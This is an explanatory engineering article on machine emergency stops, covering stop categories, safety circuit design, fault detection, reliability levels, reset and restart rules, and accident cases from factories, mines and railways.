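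Category 2 calls for caution because the stop stays safe only while the sensor, the monitoring software and the cut-off all keep working, possibly for many minutes with people inside the machine. After a category 0 or 1 stop, the motor already has no torque, and only the block that keeps torque from returning has to hold. The ban on category 2 emergency stops makes most sense where nothing needs power to stay safe. Where something does, *Stop Categories* describes category 2 as probably the best choice for a normal stop, but designers of emergency stops have to find another solution.

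### Loads that fall when the power goes

A vertical axis, such as a drilling head that moves up and down on a column, falls if its motor loses torque and nothing else holds it. The usual safeguard is a spring-loaded brake that clamps shut when its current is cut. If the brake takes a tenth of a second to close, the head falls about 5 centimetres and is moving at 1 metre per second when the brake grips, which is enough to break a hand.

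A category 1 stop avoids the fall by braking the motor before cutting its power. In Kollmorgen's *Wiring Example Emergency Stop with Stop Category 1* (2014), the drive first brakes the motor electronically. Once the speed falls below a set value, the holding brake closes and the drive's output shuts off. When two timers run out, they disconnect the mains and the supply to the brake, so the brake closes even if the electronic part of the sequence fails.

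ISO counts blocking the fluid supply to a hydraulic cylinder as removing its power. If the valve that does this also closes the return line, the trapped oil holds up a heavy press ram. Otherwise, the oil drains out and the ram comes down on whatever is underneath.

Magnetic chucks on grinding machines can stay on during an emergency stop without breaking the rule that power must be removed. The stop categories cover only machine actuators, which produce motion, and a chuck prevents it. The first edition, ISO (1996), required that "the operation of the machine" stop, though a note already allowed chucks to keep running. In 2006 ISO narrowed the requirement to hazardous movements and operations, which fits the note better.

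All three editions of the standard also let designers use a predetermined shutdown sequence, in which the parts of a machine stop in a fixed order. On a grinding machine, one press of the emergency stop might immediately cut power to the table that feeds the block towards the wheel, which is a category 0 stop. The wheel would get a category 1 stop, in which the spindle drive slows it gently enough that its clamping nut does not work loose, and then loses its torque. The magnet holding the block would stay on until somebody deliberately releases the block. Process plants use much longer sequences, sometimes with deliberate delays before a stop takes effect.

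Suspended loads add the danger of swinging. If a crane trolley moving at 1 metre per second stops abruptly, a load on a 5-metre rope swings about 70 centimetres past the trolley. Slowing the trolley over a few seconds reduces the swing but carries the load further towards anyone in its way. An electromagnet that lifts scrap drops its load if it loses power. The scope clause in EVS's issue of IEC 60204-1 refers designers of hoisting machines to a separate electrical standard, IEC 60204-32.

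### The choice comes before the emergency

ISO requires a risk assessment of the machine to determine whether its emergency stop is category 0 or 1. A drive's manufacturer can't do this assessment, because the same drive might run a fan in one factory and lift a press ram in another. IEC's drive standard therefore doesn't cover hazard analysis or which safety functions an application needs. The machine builder has to work out how long the dangerous part would coast, whether anything would fall, how likely the drive is to have caused the emergency, and whether a mechanical brake could stop the part instead of the drive.

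The answers have to cover every state of the machine. Suppose the designer of the drum tested the 9-second timer with the drum empty, and a full load doubles the inertia to 10 kg m². Braking now takes 15 seconds, so the timer removes the torque while the drum is still turning at about 600 rpm, and the drum coasts for another two minutes. A 16-second timer would give the drum time to stop, but it would also let a faulty drive act on the motor for 16 seconds. A mechanical brake would avoid both problems, as would SS1-r with limits that suit the heaviest load.

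Nobody reopens these questions once the machine is running. During a category 1 stop the drive may recalculate the motor current thousands of times a second, but the calculations affect only how the drum slows. Pressing the button has already started a sequence that ends with the power off, and the controller cannot cancel it to keep the drum turning. SS1-r adds a decision at run time, but that decision can only bring the power cut forward, when the deceleration deviates from its limits.

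This arrangement works only if the designer has identified a state in which the machine is safe without power. The drum is safe once it is still, and the drilling head is safe once its brake has closed. Such a state is harder to identify for machines that need power to stay upright.

### Robots that fall over

A person standing still constantly makes small corrections to keep from tipping over, and a two-legged robot does the same with its motors. If the motors lose torque, the robot collapses. When a robot 1.7 metres tall, with its centre of mass at 0.85 metres, falls while walking at 1.5 metres per second, the fall releases about seven times the energy of its walking motion. If its joints stayed stiff, its head would hit the floor, or a person, at about 7 metres per second. Limp knees would make the fall slower and less predictable.

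Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision*, a trade-press article with ties to the safety-equipment vendor FORT Robotics, argues that a category 0 stop on a walking humanoid can be more dangerous than the hazard that prompted it, because the robot loses power and falls. FORT has a commercial interest in the problem, but the claim is physically sound, at least when someone is standing close to the robot. If the robot is alone on the far side of a fence, the fall costs only a repair.

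One alternative is a category 1 stop in which the robot halts, kneels or sits, and then loses power. Four-legged robots can do this more easily because they can sink onto their bellies from a low height. Even so, Rainbow Robotics' *Emergency Stop Procedures* for its RBQ robot tells users to allow up to about 1 metre for a safety-related stop on flat ground, and more on slopes or uneven floors.

A humanoid needs a working balance controller to sit down, and that controller may be the part that has failed. If the timer on the drum runs out, the operator is no worse off than with a category 0 stop, provided that the drive has not made the drum go faster. If the timer runs out while a humanoid is halfway through a crouch, the robot falls, which is what the crouch was meant to prevent. Without a timer, though, a malfunctioning robot could stay under power indefinitely. The designer has to choose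 a time limit long enough for a working robot to get down on a poor floor and short enough to contain a faulty one, and there may be no value that does both well. A robot that freezes while standing would be making a category 2 stop, which the general emergency stop rule does not allow.

No published ISO standard covers this case for industrial robots. According to the proposal for a new one, posted by the British standards body BSI, the standard for driverless trucks excludes balancing robots, and ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, does not address the risks of moving around. ISO 13482, which covers service robots, does not apply to industrial workplaces. The new standard, ISO 25785-1, would fill this gap. ISO's draft, *Robotics*, covers industrial robots with legs or wheels that "could become unstable in the absence of power". It excludes robots in homes, robots that a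 person steers continuously, and any workplace open to the public.

Novanta, which takes part in the working group, reports in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026) that drafting began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable. In June 2026 ISO's catalogue listed the text as a committee draft under consultation, so wider comment and voting were still to come. DIN, the German standards body, lists a parallel European project that began in January 2026. People from the robot makers Boston Dynamics and Agility Robotics are among the leaders of the American delegation, according to Tech Briefs' *Safety in Motion*.

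Novanta says the group wants to define safety outcomes and let manufacturers work out how to achieve them. That may be sensible while designs are changing so fast, but it could leave each manufacturer to decide how its robot gets to the ground. As a type C standard, ISO 25785-1 could also depart from the general rule and permit a powered stop for robots that cannot safely lose power.

If the standard stays on schedule, it will be published around July 2028, about eighteen months after the EU's new Machinery Regulation starts to apply. Until then, a company that sells a walking robot to European factories must meet the general emergency stop requirements through its own risk assessment.

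## How the circuit keeps the stop out of the control software's reach

Whichever stop category the designer picks, the ordinary control system must not be able to block or delay a person's stop command before it reaches the motor's power supply. In the classic design, the wiring ensures this. The production software can call for the motor to run, but the motor gets power only while a second, separate circuit is closed, and the emergency stop device opens that circuit.

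### From the button to the motor

Suppose the conveyor has a push-button as well as a rope. While the belt runs, a small current flows through two pairs of closed contacts inside the button. Pressing the button pushes both pairs apart. ISO requires direct opening action, meaning that the button's movement separates the contacts through rigid parts, without relying on a spring. A surge of current sometimes melts a spot on the contacts and welds them together. A spring may be too weak to break the weld, but a person can usually press hard enough to break it.

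The two pairs of contacts feed a safety relay, a small unit that contains two ordinary relays. Each is a switch that an electromagnet holds closed against a spring. When the button interrupts the current, both electromagnets lose power and the springs open the switches. This cuts the current to two contactors, which are larger switches of the same kind, built to carry a motor's current. The motor's supply runs through one contactor and then the other, so either can cut it alone. A Pilz poster on functional safety shows this arrangement, with contactors KM1 and KM2 ahead of a three-phase motor. The whole sequence typically takes less than a tenth of a second.

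The relays and contactors depend on springs to open, since nobody forces them open by hand. A weld can keep one closed, so the designer fits two.

The controller's command to start the belt has to pass through the safety relay's contacts to reach the contactors. Once those contacts are open, no current gets through, whatever the program outputs. Most designers also run a spare contact back to the controller, only to signal that the belt has stopped so that the program doesn't keep feeding boxes onto it. In the 1996 edition, ISO counted the contactors as part of the emergency stop "even if they are also used for the normal operation". Sharing them is acceptable because the controller and the safety relay can each open a contactor to stop the belt, and neither can keep the belt running once the other has done so.

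### Why loss of signal means stop

The belt runs only while a steady current flows through the stop circuit, so a torn cable, loose terminal, blown fuse or failed power supply stops it at once. A designer could instead use open contacts that close to send a stop signal, and the button would work just as well on the day it was installed. But if a forklift tore the cable a year later, the belt would keep running and the button would no longer work, and nobody would find out until someone pressed it.

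This design causes more needless stops, which can do damage of their own. A maintenance worker who is tired of a loose terminal halting the line may bridge it with wire, which disables the button just as the torn cable would have. The only good solution is to fix the terminal.

Hauke, Schaefer and colleagues call this the de-energization principle in *Functional safety of machine controls* (2019), a handbook from the research institute of Germany's statutory accident insurers. The principle also simplifies the safety analysis. If a machine presents no hazard without power, the designer can leave the motor out of the calculation, because a motor with no current cannot drive anything. On a vertical axis, however, the holding brake or the valve that traps the oil becomes part of the safety system and has to meet its requirements.

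The same thinking applies to mechanical parts. In 1996 ISO required a broken or detached emergency-stop rope to generate a stop command automatically, though it allowed other measures in exceptional places such as open-cast mines. Commonly, the rope's tension holds a switch in a middle position, and the contacts open if the rope is pulled or goes slack. Push-buttons have a similar weakness because their contacts often sit in a separate block clipped to the back. If the block falls off, pressing the button no longer interrupts the current. Manufacturers sell blocks with an extra contact that opens when the block comes loose.

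If the button breaks and can no longer both send the stop command and latch in its stop position, ISO gives priority to sending the command.

### Faults and what catches them

A torn wire stops the machine, so people notice the fault. The dangerous faults leave the machine running normally, and designers need another way to detect them before a second fault disables the stop.

Suppose the contactor KM1 welds shut. At the next stop, KM2 opens and the belt halts as usual, so nobody notices. But each contactor has a small auxiliary contact rigidly linked to its main contacts, so the auxiliary contact cannot close while a main contact is welded. The safety relay checks that both auxiliary contacts are closed before it allows the next start. The belt therefore will not start, and an electrician replaces KM1 before KM2 is likely to weld too.

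This check happens only when the machine starts. A ventilation fan that runs nonstop for a year is checked once that year, so a weld could go undetected for most of it. An emergency stop that people rarely press has the same problem, so ISO tells designers to consider periodic testing where operation is infrequent. For simpler circuits that have no duplicate and depend on tests alone, Hauke and colleagues give a rule of thumb from the control-system standard that tests should occur at least 100 times as often as real demands on the safety function. If tests occur only 25 times as often, the designer can compensate by adding 10% to the estimated failure rate.

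Short circuits are harder to detect. The button has two circuits, each with a wire going out to a contact and another coming back. If a trolley crushes the cable, the return wire of the first circuit may touch the outgoing wire of the second. Current then reaches the safety relay without passing through the first contact, and pressing the button no longer interrupts that circuit. The second contact still stops the belt. But one blow can press all four wires together and bypass both contacts, so the relay can't rely on the next press to reveal the fault. It has to check for shorts between the circuits while the machine runs. Some relays feed the two circuits with opposite polarity, so that a short between them draws a heavy current and trips the supply. Others interrupt each circuit in turn for about a thousandth of a second, too briefly for the contactors to react, and check that the interruption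 appears only in that circuit.

A safety relay can detect a third kind of fault and then clear it before anyone has repaired it. On a long line, builders often wire several buttons in series to one relay. Suppose a short bypasses one of the two contacts in button A. When somebody presses A, only one circuit opens. The belt stops, and the relay blocks a restart because the two circuits don't match. The operator, not knowing why, tries the other buttons. Pressing and releasing button B opens and closes both circuits properly, so the relay clears the fault. The line now runs, but one more fault could disable button A. Engineers call this fault masking. Giving every button its own input on the relay prevents it but requires more cable and more inputs.

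Hauke and colleagues classify one of their worked circuits, a chain of emergency stop devices, as Category 3. This is one of five types of circuit structure in the control-system standard and is unrelated to stop categories. In a Category 3 circuit, no single fault may disable the safety function, but several undetected faults together still can.

Wireless stations have no wire to break, so the designer has to replace the steady current with regular messages. A crane operator's radio station might send a coded signal twenty times a second. If the receiver on the crane gets no valid signal for half a second, it opens the stop circuit. A flat battery, a dropped station or a blocked signal then has the same effect as a torn cable. Under section 1.2.1 of Annex III, the EU Machinery Regulation does not allow a failed or faulty wireless connection to lead to a hazardous situation, but it does not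 prescribe a method for preventing this.

The waiting time is a compromise between stopping quickly and avoiding false stops. With a wait of half a second, a trolley moving at one metre per second travels half a metre before the receiver treats the signal as lost. If the designer cuts the wait to a tenth of a second, any lorry that passes between the operator and the crane may trigger a stop.

Stations that workers can unplug create a different danger, which no relay can detect. The red button on a disconnected pendant looks just like a working one, and somebody who grabs the wrong pendant in an emergency loses critical seconds. ISO therefore warned designers in 2006 to avoid confusion between active and inactive controls.

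### How reliable the circuit has to be

ISO 13849-1, the control-system standard, sorts the ability to perform a safety function into five performance levels, from a to e, according to how often the function fails dangerously per hour of operation. The table below lists the limits as reproduced by Hauke and colleagues, and its last column converts them into years of continuous running.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | On average, one dangerous failure in |
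|---|---|---|
| a | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 1 to 11 years |
| b | 0.000003 to 0.00001 | 11 to 38 years |
| c | 0.000001 to 0.000003 | 38 to 114 years |
| d | 0.0000001 to 0.000001 | 114 to 1,140 years |
| e | 0.00000001 to 0.0000001 | 1,140 to 11,400 years |

The designer determines the level a safety function needs by judging whether the injury would be slight or serious, whether people are in the danger zone often or rarely, and whether they could avoid the harm once it begins. More than once every 15 minutes counts as often. The handbook gives the example of a paper-cutting guillotine. Its knife can amputate, the operator reaches under it all day, and the knife drops too fast to escape, so the guillotine's safety functions need level e.

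Hauke and colleagues point out that an emergency stop, as a complementary protective measure, by definition has no required performance level. They still conclude that the requirements apply, because IEC 60204-1 demands an appropriate level of safety performance from control circuits, and because a backup for the guards has to work when the guards fail. Machine builders commonly cite level c as the minimum for any emergency stop under the 2015 edition of ISO 13850, with a higher level where the risk assessment calls for one. The guillotine's emergency stop reaches level e at little extra cost because it uses the existing safety functions, provided that the button has two circuits. Springs lift the knife and the clamping bar to free a trapped hand, so the release needs no power.

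Contactors wear out with use, so a designer estimates their reliability from the number of operations. The usual formula is

MTTFD = B10D / (0.1 × operations per year)

MTTFD is the mean time to a dangerous failure, in years. B10D is the number of operations after which 10% of a sample have failed dangerously, and a common reference value for a contactor that switches its full rated current is 1,300,000. MTTFD is B10D divided by a tenth of the yearly operations. If the conveyor runs 4,000 hours a year and starts once every four minutes, the contactor switches 60,000 times a year, so its MTTFD is 1,300,000 / 6,000, or about 217 years.

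The figure of 217 years means that among 217 such contactors in use, roughly one will fail dangerously each year until wear makes the estimate invalid. It does not mean that a single contactor will last that long. At 60,000 operations a year, a tenth of them will have failed this way after about 21.7 years, and the designer should have the contactor replaced by then. The formula includes 0.1 because, if failures occur at a constant rate, 10% of the parts fail in about a tenth of the mean time to failure.

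The result also depends more on how often the machine starts than on how often someone presses the emergency stop, because ordinary production starts wear out the contactors. If a new schedule starts the belt every minute instead of every four, the mean time drops to about 54 years and the replacement interval to less than five and a half.

A mean time of 217 years corresponds to about 0.0000005 dangerous failures per hour, which would be level d. But ISO 13849-1 caps a single circuit at 100 years, which gives level c. The button and the relay add their own failure rates. This result matches the handbook's simplest example with an emergency stop device, a single circuit that reaches level c.

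The second contactor helps mainly because the safety relay monitors both. Over 20 years, each contactor has about a 9% chance of welding. Without monitoring, the chance that both weld in that time is about 1 in 130. If the relay checks them at every start, both would have to weld between the same two starts, and the chance over 20 years falls to around 1 in 140 million.

That last number is not credible, because it assumes that the two contactors fail independently. They may come from the same faulty batch, sit in the same overheated cabinet, or both weld shut when a short circuit sends a huge current through them. The standard therefore requires measures against common causes of failure, such as separating the cables or using parts of different makes. Hauke and colleagues add that even the most favourable failure figures don't help if the designer has overlooked something fundamental, such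 as the environment in which the machine will run.

### From hard-wired parts to programmable ones

For a long time, the rules kept software out of the emergency stop altogether. The 1997 edition of IEC 60204-1 required a category 0 emergency stop to use only hard-wired electromechanical components, which an electrician could trace from end to end with a meter. The stop could not depend on electronic logic or on commands sent over a network. The 2005 edition dropped that restriction and accepted electronic systems that meet the functional safety standards.

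By then engineers had a better way to judge such systems. The first edition of ISO 13849-1, from 1999, was based on the European standard EN 954-1:1996, which classified circuits by how they behave when a part fails, but not by how likely the failure is. That works for a few relays, but a processor with millions of transistors has too many possible failures to check one by one. The second edition, from 2006, introduced performance levels, which let designers compare relay circuits and programmable ones on the same scale. The fourth edition, from 2023, has a separate clause on safety software and states that the safety-related parts may be hardware or a combination of hardware and software, and may be "separate from the machine control system or an integral part of it".

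ZVEI, a German trade association for the electrical industry, notes that machine builders increasingly use configurable or programmable safety systems. The main one is the safety-rated programmable controller, an industrial computer built for safety functions. It typically runs the safety program on two processors and compares their results. If the results differ or one of its constant self-tests fails, the controller switches off its outputs, which stops the machine. One controller can replace dozens of safety relays on a long production line. It can also read each button separately, which removes the masking problem.

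Two ordinary controllers side by side do not give the same protection. Hauke and colleagues explain that a single overvoltage in the power supply can knock out both. If both run the same program, they also share its mistakes, so comparing them reveals a broken processor but not a wrong instruction. The handbook recommends diversity, meaning different hardware or software for the two halves, as in its guillotine example.

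The button still needs mechanical direct opening contacts, whatever device reads them. Designers may leave certain faults out of their analysis if experience shows that these faults practically never occur. One example is a direct opening contact that fails to open under the force of a hand. The companion standard, ISO 13849-2, sets out the conditions for such exclusions, and ISO (2026) has circulated a draft revision of it.

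### Independence inside a computer

An emergency stop that passes through software can still be independent of the production program. It must meet the same test as a relay circuit: the program may request a stop and detect that one has happened, but nothing it does can keep the machine running.

On a safety-rated controller, the production program and the safety program can share a housing. Designers then have to show that the production program cannot write to the safety program's memory, use up its processing time, or change its settings. The handbook's template for a safety specification has an entry for how the designer will keep each safety function free from interference by non-safety functions, and another for which safety function has priority when two act at once. For writing the safety program, ISO distinguishes limited-variability languages, in which engineers join ready-made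 blocks such as "emergency stop" and "light curtain", from general programming languages, in which they can write anything and therefore make more mistakes.

Changing a hardwired stop circuit requires physical access to the cabinet, whereas software can be altered remotely. The EU's new rules reflect this by requiring control systems to withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" that could create a hazard. Manufacturers must identify the software and data that are critical for safety, protect them against accidental or deliberate corruption, and build the machine to collect evidence of any intervention in its software. The record of uploaded safety software versions must stay available for five years after each upload so that an authority can check it.

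For a simple machine with one button and one motor, the safety relay is probably still the better choice, because there is less to get wrong and less to attack. On a production line with forty buttons and a dozen guards, the relay wiring becomes so complicated that mistakes in it are hard to find, and the programmable system's constant self-tests may well make it safer.

### Machines that learn

Software that rewrites its own rules is harder to check because nobody can inspect its future rules in advance. The Regulation's ban on dangerous changes to the safety limits therefore covers the learning phase as well as normal operation. The European Union adds three requirements for self-evolving machines. The control system must not cause the machine to act beyond its defined task and movement space. Where software performs a safety function, the system must be able to record data on its safety-related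 decisions, and those data must be kept for a year. It must also be possible "at all times to correct" the machine so that it stays safe.

Suppose a warehouse robot learns faster routes. The manufacturer's risk assessment sets a top speed of 1.5 metres per second, and a separate safety controller measures wheel speed and cuts the torque above that limit. The robot can learn to take corners later or avoid a busy aisle, but it cannot learn to drive at 2 metres per second because the learning software has no access to the limit. The main advantage of this arrangement is that the designer doesn't need to predict what the robot will learn.

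This arrangement covers only the quantities somebody thought to limit. A robot that stays below 1.5 metres per second and inside its area can still learn to leave pallets in front of a fire exit, and a person would have to notice and press the stop button.

The Regulation does not define what it means to "correct" a machine. It might mean that the manufacturer can send a software update, that an operator can overrule a particular action, or that a technician can return the robot to an earlier state. An emergency stop alone would be a weak form of correction, since the robot would behave the same way after restarting. An update that takes a week to prepare is also hard to reconcile with the words "at all times", so manufacturers will probably need a quicker remedy as well, such as a mode in which the robot switches to fixed rules.

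The stop itself is more clearly protected, because the rule that nothing may block a stop command makes no exception for learned behaviour. The Regulation does not forbid a manufacturer to put learning software in the path of the stop, but the manufacturer would then have the difficult task of showing that the software could not block the command in any state it might ever reach. With a separate circuit, the manufacturer can use a diagram to show that the software has no connection through which it could block the command.

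## Why release and restart need separate human actions

After the separate circuit stops the conveyor, the factory will eventually need to run it again. By then somebody may be leaning into the machine to free a colleague's sleeve, and a restart at that moment can do more harm than the original accident. The rules therefore divide the return to production into steps, and a person has to take each one.

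Suppose a sleeve gets caught in a conveyor and a packer presses the emergency stop button. The button opens the circuit, which stops the belt, and a mechanical latch holds the button in when the packer lets go. The packer frees the sleeve, checks that nobody else is near the rollers, and twists the button until it springs out. The belt stays still until somebody presses the start button on the control panel.

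| Step | What a person does | What the machine may do | What it must not do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press | operates the device once | brake, cut its power, make protective movements such as opening a pair of rollers | finish its production cycle first |
| Latched stop | lets go, helps, looks for the cause | keep a brake or a magnetic chuck working | obey a start command for the stopped parts |
| Release | returns the device to its normal position by hand | become ready to start | start moving |
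| Start | operates a separate start control | run | move before people in the danger zone can get clear |

In clause 4.1.1.2 of the 2015 edition of its emergency stop standard, ISO requires the stop to last until somebody resets it by hand. Until then, no start command may take effect on the operations it has stopped. Clause 4.1.6 of the 2006 edition also requires that reset be possible only at the place where somebody triggered the stop, and that the machine stay still until somebody has reset every device used to stop it. In both editions, the reset itself must not start the machine.

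The condition that every device be released matters when two people stop the machine for different reasons. The packer might press a button because of the sleeve while a cleaner at the far end pulls the rope because a bearing is smoking. If releasing the packer's button were enough, the conveyor could start again with the bearing still smoking.

Under section 1.2.4.3 of Annex III to the European Union's Machinery Regulation, releasing an emergency stop device must not restart the machinery "but only permit restarting". The European Union also forbids devices that can latch without sending a stop command. Otherwise, a worker at an idle machine could see a half-pressed button latched in place, assume that the stop was in force, and reach inside.

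### What the 2006 edition made explicit

The two changes ISO highlighted in 2006, manual reset and mechanical latching, make it harder for a stop to end unless someone decides to end it.

Requiring a manual reset prevents a timer or program from ending the stop by itself. People often press the button because of dangers that no sensor detects, so a program that waited for normal readings could release the stop immediately, while someone's arm was still between the rollers.

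A mechanically latched button stays in after someone presses it, so the device itself holds the stop. If the button instead sprang back and a controller stored the fact that it had been pressed, a brief power failure could erase that record, and a start command would work again while a packer was still bent over the belt. A latched button avoids this because its contacts are still apart when the power returns. The European Union separately requires that the return of power not start a machine unexpectedly. The latch also helps people find the trouble, because on a line with forty buttons, the one that is still in marks the place where somebody saw a danger.

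The operator of a wireless control station carries the emergency stop button around, so it can be released far from where it was pressed. A crane operator could press it beside the load and release it in the canteen. ISO gave the reset of wireless stations its own clause in 2015.

### Looking along the rope

A pulled rope gives people less information than a pressed button. The switch at the end of the rope latches no matter where along the belt somebody pulled, so a person at the switch can't tell whether the trouble is two metres away or two hundred. In 2006 ISO recommended placing the reset where the whole rope is visible. It also required the instructions for use to state that, before the reset, people must inspect the machinery along the whole rope to find out why somebody pulled it.

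On a 300-metre conveyor, the walk takes about four minutes. If a minute of standstill costs 100 (an invented figure), the walk costs 400. If a severe injury costs 5,000,000, as assumed earlier, the walk pays for itself if it prevents more than one such injury per 12,500 restarts. Even if nine in ten pulls are mistaken, it only has to prevent one such injury per 1,250 real pulls.

No circuit can check that anyone has walked around the machine before resetting the emergency stop. The latch only makes someone go to the switch. A supervisor in a hurry can reset it without looking up, and the separate start command is then the last chance to notice somebody in the rollers.

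Ezel's *Secretary of Labor v. Wolf Mountain Coal, Inc*, a legal website's copy of a 2015 decision by a US mine-safety judge, describes an inspection at a coal plant near Decker, Montana, in May 2014. A federal inspector had an employee pull the emergency cord on each conveyor, and every belt stopped at once. All but one stayed still after the reset, as they should. The last belt started as soon as the employee reset the stop by pushing the lever in and turning it. He was crouching beside the frame, seemed surprised, and could not have seen the whole belt from there. The inspector put the distance between belt and person at 8 to 12 inches (20 to 30 centimetres) and testified that the belt would have pulled anyone it caught into a pulley.

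No one was injured. The company tested its cords every week, although the law required only monthly tests, and the judge concluded that the fault had developed since the last test. He found no negligence and cut the proposed penalty from $207 to $100. He also noted that the greatest hazard was absent because the cord still stopped the belt. This kind of fault doesn't affect stopping, so people discover it only when they reset the switch, within reach of the belt.

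### Machines that restart by themselves

Under section 1.2.3 of Annex III, a person must restart a machine by deliberately using a control meant for that purpose, whatever caused the stoppage. But the European Union lets a machine in automatic mode restart without intervention if this creates no hazard. A conveyor might pause because the packing table is full and continue when a sensor detects a free space. A press might resume when an arm leaves its light curtain, if the gap behind the beams is too narrow for anyone to stand in. In both cases a sensor caused the stop, so the same sensor can detect when the reason for stopping has gone. The clause on emergency stops has no such exception.

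A narrow reading of the two rules may still allow a conveyor to restart without anyone pressing start. If somebody releases the emergency stop while the controller is in automatic mode, the release itself starts nothing, but the next box to pass a sensor might start the belt. A person caught in the rollers is in the same danger whether the belt starts on release or two seconds later. The safer design takes the machine out of automatic mode at every emergency stop, so that nothing moves until somebody presses start.

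Automatic movement is a hazard when people can enter the area where the machine moves. Safety+Health's *FACEValue* recounts the death of a worker in a palletizer, a machine that stacks goods on pallets. He was working overtime after a full second shift when he entered the hoist area to position a pallet. The machine was in automatic mode and nobody had locked it out. The hoist rose and crushed him, probably as part of a normal cycle.

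A program can also start a dangerous movement during an emergency stop, as *Machine installer prosecuted for dangerous programming faults* reports. A maintenance technician had activated the emergency stop and was using a mirror to check a sensor, with his wrist beneath a hanging sheet of laminated glass that weighed about a ton. When a colleague moved past another sensor, the machine released the sheet, which severed the technician's hand. Surgeons reattached it with partial success. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) found faults in the program that controlled the glass. Cutting power to the motors could not have made this machine safe, because the sheet could fall without them.

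### Why the button does not replace the padlock

Separate release and start commands protect people from a machine that starts when a button pops out, but they don't protect a worker from a colleague who correctly performs both steps, believing the machine is empty.

In March 2023 a senior supervisor at a waste site in County Durham restarted a picking line while an employee was cleaning it. According to HSE's *Waste and recycling company fined after worker injured cleaning machinery* (2025), the supervisor had mistaken the employee for a nearby colleague in similar clothing. The line trapped the employee, who suffered a fractured shoulder, torn ligaments and a broken finger. The company had not made sure that staff isolated the line properly during cleaning, and was fined £270,000. If the employee had padlocked the isolator and kept the key, the supervisor's mistake would not have started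 the line.

The employer in Michigan State University's *Case 175* had installed an emergency stop earlier that year, after a near miss on a machine that draws pipe with a moving carriage. When a pipe grip fell off the carriage, the operator was supposed to lock the main control switch and press the emergency stop before going in to fetch it. The lock gave little protection, since a co-worker could undo it by turning the switch.

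A 26-year-old operator with about three weeks' experience on the machine went in after a grip. A co-worker who did not know the machine came to help and tried to "jog" the carriage (move it a little at a time). The labels on the panel were hard to read, and he apparently pressed the return button instead. The carriage came back at full speed and crushed the operator's head.

The plant supervisor reported that the emergency stop button was pressed in, and it worked in a test the next day. Nobody knows whether the operator pressed it on the way into the machine or the co-worker pressed it after the accident. If the operator had pressed it and nobody had released it, the return command should have had no effect, so the co-worker probably pressed it. State inspectors cited the employer because the firm "relies on an emergency stop to protect workers" inside the machine.

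Workers can also press the wrong button. *Employee's fingers amputated in die machine*, a summary from the US workplace safety regulator OSHA, describes a 1993 accident in which an employee reached into a machine with his right hand to dislodge some material. With his left hand, he tried to press the emergency stop so that the machine would not start. He hit the jog button instead, and the machine amputated four of his fingers.

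Someone far away can defeat a stop without touching the device. In March 2018 Hubert Grubbs Jr., a 29-year-old belt foreman at a Kentucky coal mine, was kneeling on a conveyor belt to join its two cut ends. His co-worker had turned off the belt at a nearby switch. It was an ordinary on/off switch rather than an emergency stop, but the two men relied on it in the same way. MSHA's *Fatality #4*, the official investigation report, traces the restart to a point nearly 180 metres away, where a mine examiner's vehicle had pulled apart the wires of another belt switch. The examiner, who had no training for that circuit, reconnected the wires by matching their colours. This let control current bypass all the switches farther into the mine, including the one the co-worker had turned off.

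The belt started, and a loose chain from the clamping gear caught Grubbs. The belt carried him 585 feet (nearly 180 metres) before it stopped. He died about an hour later.

The crew should have locked the power off at a disconnect switch about 410 metres away, a ten-minute ride through the mine. Grubbs was carrying a padlock. His co-worker told investigators that crews locked out most of the time, but that his crew had not done so that night because its third member was absent. A monitored emergency stop circuit would probably have detected the bad wiring, but anyone could still have released the stop. The mine's new policy ties the restart to the person at risk, because whoever does the work keeps the key and only that person may remove the lock.

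### Anyone may stop, fewer may start

ISO says the emergency stop device should be within easy reach of the operator "and others who could need to actuate it". Starting the machine has more conditions. Under section 1.2.2 of Annex III, the operator must be able to see from the control position that the danger zone is empty, or the control system must prevent a start while somebody is inside. If neither is possible, the European Union requires a warning signal that gives people enough time to leave or prevent the start.

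ISO requires the reset to be an intentional human action, but anyone may perform it. Many companies go further and let only an authorised person release the stop, for instance with a key. A key makes a thoughtless release less likely, but if the keyholder is often away, workers will be tempted to leave the key in the button.

Stops and restarts are treated differently because a confirmation prompt before a stop is dangerous, while one before a restart delays production by only a few seconds. Freeing a trapped person is an exception. The rollers have to open at once, so the rescuer does not have to go through the restart procedure first.

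The European Union's rules for autonomous mobile machines, such as driverless warehouse trucks, blur the difference between stopping and starting. A remote supervisor may stop a truck, start it or move it to a safe position, but the system must allow these actions only while the supervisor can see the truck's movement and working area, directly or indirectly, and the protective devices are working. Read literally, this means that a supervisor who relies on a camera could not stop the truck remotely if the camera failed. The rules partly make up for this by requiring that the truck be unable to operate when the supervisory function is inactive, and that it perform its safety functions by itself. Whether a failed camera stops the truck then depends on whether the manufacturer treats losing the picture as losing supervision.

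## Systems that delay or filter a stop signal

On a conveyor, the emergency stop rope must cut the motor's power directly. Trains, chemical plants and cars follow other rules, and in some of these systems a timer, a vote among sensors or another person's decision comes between the stop signal and the stop. Engineers have long accepted some of these arrangements, but others came under scrutiny only after people died.

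### Passenger alarms on trains

In 1868 British law first required a way for railway passengers to communicate with the crew, but it gave passengers no control over the brakes. By 1933 passengers could stop the train by pulling a handle. On today's carriages, Perez explains, the alarm applies the brakes at a platform, but between stations the train keeps going while the driver decides whether to stop there or carry on to the next platform. The European standard for these alarms, EN 16334-1, allows the driver to "keep the train moving or to stop the train at a safe ...".

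The European Union's 2014 technical specification for passenger trains requires a train to brake automatically if the driver has not acknowledged the alarm after 10 seconds, give or take one. The driver can cancel this braking at any time. If the train is standing at a platform or just leaving one, the alarm makes it brake at once, and the driver can release the brakes only after it has stopped.

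Tunnels are the main reason for the difference. Suppose smoke fills a carriage of an underground train running at 60 km/h, one kilometre short of the next station, with 500 people on board. If the driver carries on, the doors open onto a platform in a little over a minute. If the train halts in the tunnel, the passengers have to climb down onto the track. At one person every two seconds through a single exit, the last passenger gets out after about 17 minutes and still has to walk to the station. But if a door catches a passenger's coat as the train pulls out, the train has to brake immediately to avoid dragging the passenger further.

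The ten-second limit means the train brakes even if the driver has fainted or missed the alarm. At 160 km/h, it travels about 440 metres before it starts to brake.

Railways treated the absence of a signal as a reason to stop long before they had electronics. Guards protected a stalled train by clipping detonators, small explosive charges, to the rail behind it. A driver who ran over one had to stop and then proceed cautiously. Under the Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rule book, the driver had to assume danger if no further signal followed.

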